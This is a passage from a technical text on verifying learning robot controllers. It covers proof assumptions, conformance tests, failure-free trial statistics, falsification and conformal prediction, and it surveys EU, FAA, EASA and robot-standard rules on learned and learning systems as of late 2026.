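A structured model also limits which changes the controller can handle. The pendulum's controller can compensate for a heavier load, within the motor's limits, by adjusting its estimate of the weight. But no weight estimate can represent a loose bearing, and the controller would keep adjusting the estimate in response to movements that the weight didn't cause.

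## From a proof about a model to a physical robot in use

A loose bearing can also invalidate a proof about a controller that never changes, because the proof describes a machine with tight bearings. Van Wesel and Goodloe warn in their 2017 NASA report, *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, that one violated assumption can undo all the verification that depends on it. They want engineers to write down every assumption about the robot's surroundings, hardware, training data and learning algorithm.

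These assumptions depend on each other. A sensor may be accurate only within a certain temperature range. On a colder day its readings are wrong, and if the robot learns from them, the error can affect everything the policy does afterwards.

Van Wesel and Goodloe give the example of a gearbox that learns when to shift. It is rewarded for bringing the car quickly to 30 metres per second, but the engine must not exceed 6,000 revolutions per minute. They assume that the sensors are accurate to 5% and never fail, and that the road is never steeper than 20%. The sensor may then read only 5,700 when the engine is at 6,000, so a safety check has to act at 5,700. If the sensor's error grows to 10%, the engine can reach 6,000 while the sensor reads 5,400, and the check does not act.

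### Errors that a disturbance bound does not cover

Proofs often treat modelling errors as outside disturbances that stay below a fixed limit, such as the 0.2 N·m assumed for the pendulum. Contact can produce disturbances above any such limit. If the weight on the rod is moving at 1 metre per second and a hard obstacle stops it within 5 milliseconds, the average torque is 200 N·m, a thousand times the limit. The engineer must either model the collision or prove that it cannot happen.

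Friction changes over time, as the dust under the Open Ant showed. When a 1.2 kg robot stands on four legs, each foot carries about 3 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, a foot can push sideways with 1.8 newtons before it slips. If dust halves the coefficient, the limit drops to 0.9 newtons, and a robot whose gait needs more will slip.

Delays can matter more than pushes. Suppose the pendulum's braking torque arrives 0.1 seconds late because a camera and a large network take that long, and the motor does nothing in the meantime. The largest recoverable speed at upright then falls from 1.61 to about 1.18 radians per second, whereas pushes of up to 0.2 N·m only reduced it to 1.55. A proof can account for a known delay if the state includes the commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect. With one command every 0.02 seconds, a 0.1-second delay adds five numbers to the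 two in the pendulum's state.

The requirement may also leave out a hazard. Holding the rod at 0.4 radians satisfies the angle limit but takes a constant torque of 3.82 N·m, which may overheat a motor built for short efforts. Some requirements are hard to state precisely. Van Wesel and Goodloe give the example that a learner "should not behave erratically", and warn that a more precise version may stop covering other unwanted behaviour. For example, a rule against shifting gears twice in a row still allows a shift at every second step.

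### Comparing the robot with its model

Conformance checking tests whether measured behaviour stays inside the model used in the proof. For each recorded step, the engineer calculates what disturbance would explain the difference between the prediction and the measurement. For the pendulum it is

$$d_k = \frac{\omega_{k+1}-\omega_k}{0.02} - 9.81\sin\theta_k - u_k,$$

and the recording conforms if $|d_k| \le 0.2$ at every step. For a longer stretch of motion, the engineer can compute the reachable set from the recorded start and commands and check that it contains every measured state.

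Suppose the real weight is 1.2 kg instead of 1 kg. The motor then accelerates the rod less than the model predicts, and $d_k$ is one sixth of the torque. A torque of 3 N·m gives 0.5, so the model correctly fails the test. But holding the rod still within 0.1 radians of upright takes less than 1.2 N·m, which keeps $d_k$ below 0.2. The model would therefore pass a whole day of balancing despite having the wrong weight. Conformance tests, like learning, therefore need varied movements.

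Noise causes the opposite mistake. If each speed reading can be off by 0.002 radians per second, the difference between two readings can be off by 0.004. Dividing by 0.02 turns this into an error of 0.2 N·m, which alone can use up the whole allowance. Comparing readings ten steps apart reduces the error to 0.02 N·m but also averages out short pushes.

If the test fails, the engineer can correct the model or widen the disturbance bound, and must then repeat the proof. At full torque, covering the heavier weight requires a bound of 0.83 N·m. With that bound, the proof guarantees only that the motor can hold the rod up to 25 degrees, which is also the true limit for a 1.2 kg weight.

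Passing the test shows only that the model is consistent with the recordings. A model that passes is still much better than an untested assumption, and engineers can keep running the test while the robot works, as some of the safety filters described earlier do.

### Training in simulation and freezing the policy

Engineers who train a policy in simulation usually stop the learning before they copy the policy to the robot. Anyone verifying or testing the policy can then study one that no longer changes, although the simulator still differs from the physical robot.

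Measured results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that policies trained in simulation often work on the physical robot, but that their simulator scores don't reliably predict how well they will perform. All ten of the Open Ant's simulator-trained policies walked, but the simulator's ranking did not help identify the best one. Its top policy came sixth on the robot, slightly worse than the average rank of 5.5 expected from a random pick. The race car of Wendl and colleagues about doubled its reward by learning further on the hardware, though some of that gain probably came from relaxing the first policy's deliberate caution.

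A policy with frozen weights can still adapt if it has memory. For example, it can infer from the last second of motion that the floor is slippery and change its gait. A proof then has to include the memory in the state. This kind of adaptation is easier to verify than learning because the rule that updates the memory is fixed, but the memory adds dimensions that make the computation larger. The verification tools described earlier are not yet practical for the large networks that many robots now use, and most of the evidence for these networks comes from tests.

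### What trials without a failure show

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Three thousand trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. A claim of one in a million needs about three million trials, which would take one robot nearly six years at a minute per trial. If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so an engineer needs about 4,700 trials in total to claim 0.1%.

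The trials must be independent and must resemble the robot's later use. Suppose a team runs 300 trials in each of ten buildings, and whether the robot fails depends mostly on the building's floor. The team has effectively tested only ten floors. Even if the robot passes every trial, it could still fail on up to 26% of floors, at 95% confidence.

The count of trials starts again from zero whenever the policy changes. If the 3,000 trials cover ten successive versions with 300 trials each, their average failure rate is at most 0.1%, but any one version could have a rate of 1%. An eleventh version would have no trials. A small update may well leave the failure rate unchanged, but that is an assumption the earlier trials cannot confirm.

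A learner that changes only when something goes wrong can still build up a record between changes. In the last 9,600 runs of the simulated artificial pancreas, the guard never intervened, so the network did not change, and the rule gives a rate of at most 0.03% for that simulated patient and range of starting conditions.

### Searching for failures

Random trials mostly test easy cases. Falsification is a search for hard cases that steers each new trial towards failure. The search needs a score for how close a run came to breaking the requirement. Manganaris and colleagues describe signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on real-valued quantities over intervals of time, which provides such a score. For the requirement "stay within 0.5 radians for the next ten seconds", the score is the smallest value of $0.5 - |\theta|$ during the run.

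An optimiser then varies the starting state and the pushes to lower the score. If one pattern of pushes leaves a margin of 0.30 radians and another leaves 0.05, the next trials use patterns similar to the second. A score below zero means the search has found a failure.

The method needs many runs and tries to make the robot fail, so it suits a simulator better than hardware. A failure found in simulation may come from an error in the simulator, so engineers have to reproduce it on the robot, with safeguards in place, to confirm that it is real. The search can also miss a failure, because the score it minimizes can have several separate low points and the search may not find them all.

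The rule of three does not apply to these searches. Finding no failures in 10,000 deliberately difficult cases does not show that the failure rate in ordinary use is below 0.03%, although it may be more reassuring than 10,000 easy runs without a failure. Falsification has a practical advantage over counting when a controller keeps changing, because the cases in which one version failed are good first tests for the next.

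### A margin from earlier runs

Conformal prediction turns a set of past errors into a margin for the next run. Suppose an engineer runs the pendulum 99 times, simulates each run from the same start, and records the largest gap between the simulated and the measured angle. To cover the next run with 90% probability, the engineer sorts the gaps and takes number

$$\lceil (99+1) \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

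from the bottom. If that gap is 0.04 radians and the simulated path of the next run stays within 0.46 radians, the real rod stays within 0.5 radians with probability at least 90%.

The method works for any simulator and any policy, and does not require the errors to follow a known distribution. A poor simulator only widens the margin. The key assumption is that the runs are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, so the next run is no more likely to be the worst than any earlier one.

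High confidence takes many runs because, with $n$ runs, the method supports a probability of at most $n/(n+1)$. A probability of 99.9% therefore takes 999 runs. Ten hardware runs, as many as the policies in the Open Ant comparison, support at most 91%, and at that limit the margin equals the largest gap in the data. The stated probability is an average over all the sets of runs the engineer might have collected, so the true probability for one particular set can differ. With 99 runs and a stated probability of 90%, the true probability is typically within three percentage points of 90%.

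Learning breaks exchangeability because a new policy visits different states, where the simulator may be less accurate. Wear on the robot also breaks exchangeability. Adaptive versions of the method widen the margin after each miss and narrow it after successes, which keeps the long-run share of misses near the target. This is useful when misses are tolerable, but a correct average over thousands of runs offers little protection if a miss means an injury.

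### What aviation authorities accept

In 2017 van Wesel and Goodloe wrote that conventional verification applies to a system that stops learning before deployment, but that a system that keeps learning has to be checked while it runs. As an example of the first case, they cite a proposal to replace large lookup tables in aircraft fuel gauges with a verified neural network. Regulators still use this distinction.

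In their gearbox, a monitor can block any attempt to shift down from first gear, whatever the learner has learned. A limit on engine speed is harder to enforce because the monitor must predict the effect of a shift. They suggest a probabilistic requirement, such as at most a one in 100,000 chance of exceeding 6,000 revolutions per minute, but the prediction may come from a learned model. They also suggest checking only the part of the policy that each update changes, which is practical for a table but less practical for a network in which every weight affects many states.

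The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which separates "learned" AI, which is fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer may collect data in service and release an improved version of a learned system, but each version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA considers it impossible to assure each version of a learning system, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. It treats learning systems as a research topic and expects that they may need new regulations, such as rules for continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

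*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a joint draft from the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, is the first standard for machine learning in aviation. Its first issue covers only supervised learning that ends before deployment, so it excludes reinforcement learning even when the policy is frozen. It also stops at the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality, which excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

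The two bodies planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee also plans a separate study of reinforcement learning for the middle of 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is moving in a similar order. It has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that cover supervised and unsupervised learning first and will extend to reinforcement learning later, according to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace. The drone website 120magl reports that the specifications exclude online learning. In a separate discussion document, EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning and operations without a human present, and took comments until August. EASA is therefore preparing technical guidance on reinforcement learning, but this does not mean that it will accept learning in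 flight.

### What the European Union requires of machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It allows machines with "self-evolving behaviour" under several conditions. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards foreseeable from the intended evolution. The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure the data remain available for a year.

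The regulation's most important rule for an adaptive controller forbids the machine from changing its own settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. Learning is still allowed. A pendulum controller that keeps its gains within ranges where every combination is provably safe would seem to comply, as would a policy that learns behind a fixed, verified guard. A controller that explores freely and only tends to become safer would seem to violate the rule.

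The regulation is stricter when machine learning performs the safety function, for example by deciding when to stop for a person. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary, states that an outside body must assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour, as well as such systems when they are built into a machine. A policy appears to fall outside this category if it only chooses efficient movements and a conventional device provides the protection.

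The text does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a company that sells assessments of AI systems, argues that the term covers any trained model that performs a safety function, including a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. Intertek benefits from this broad reading, and "self-evolving" is an odd term for a network whose weights no longer change.

Official guidance has not settled the question. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, by the compliance firm IBF Solutions, reports that by October 2026 the editors of the European Commission's explanatory guide had not agreed on the draft about AI safety functions. The chapters published so far explain the rules on tampering and software logs, but not the rule on changes a machine makes to itself. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding.

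*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amends the EU's AI Act so that its detailed requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer designing a learning robot today therefore knows the general machinery rules but not the final AI rules.

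The AI Act lets a system that keeps learning avoid a new assessment if its provider defined the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them. The Commission does not have to carry this provision over to machinery, which may matter for learning robots, but the amendment does not prevent the Commission from writing a similar one.

### Robot safety standards

Robot standards mostly cover the protective functions around a policy. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for functions such as emergency stops, speed limits and keeping a distance from people, but has no procedure for approving a policy that learns in use. Engineers commonly design these functions to have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. They show that a design meets this target using failure data for each component, because testing the whole robot would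 take far too long.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, discourages learning inside protective functions. Its 2010 edition classes software that reconfigures itself while running as "not recommended" at the top three of its four safety levels. A manufacturer can still pair a learning policy with a conventional stop function if stopping is always safe. That works for most robot arms, but not for a walking robot that falls over when its motors switch off.

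The table shows where each text stood in early December 2026.

| Text | Status | Frozen learned policy | Policy that learns in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation of the European Union | Applies from January 2027 | Allowed; may need outside assessment if it performs a safety function | Allowed if its changes cannot create a hazard; outside assessment for safety functions |
| Roadmap of the FAA | Statement of approach | Assurance for every version | Research topic |
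| First issue of the standard from SAE International and EUROCAE | Draft | Supervised learning only, up to medium criticality | Excluded |
| AI specifications of EASA | Proposal | Supervised and unsupervised learning first | Excluded, according to 120magl |
| ISO 10218 | Published 2025 | No specific procedure | No specific procedure |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition | No specific procedure | Not recommended for safety functions at the upper three levels |
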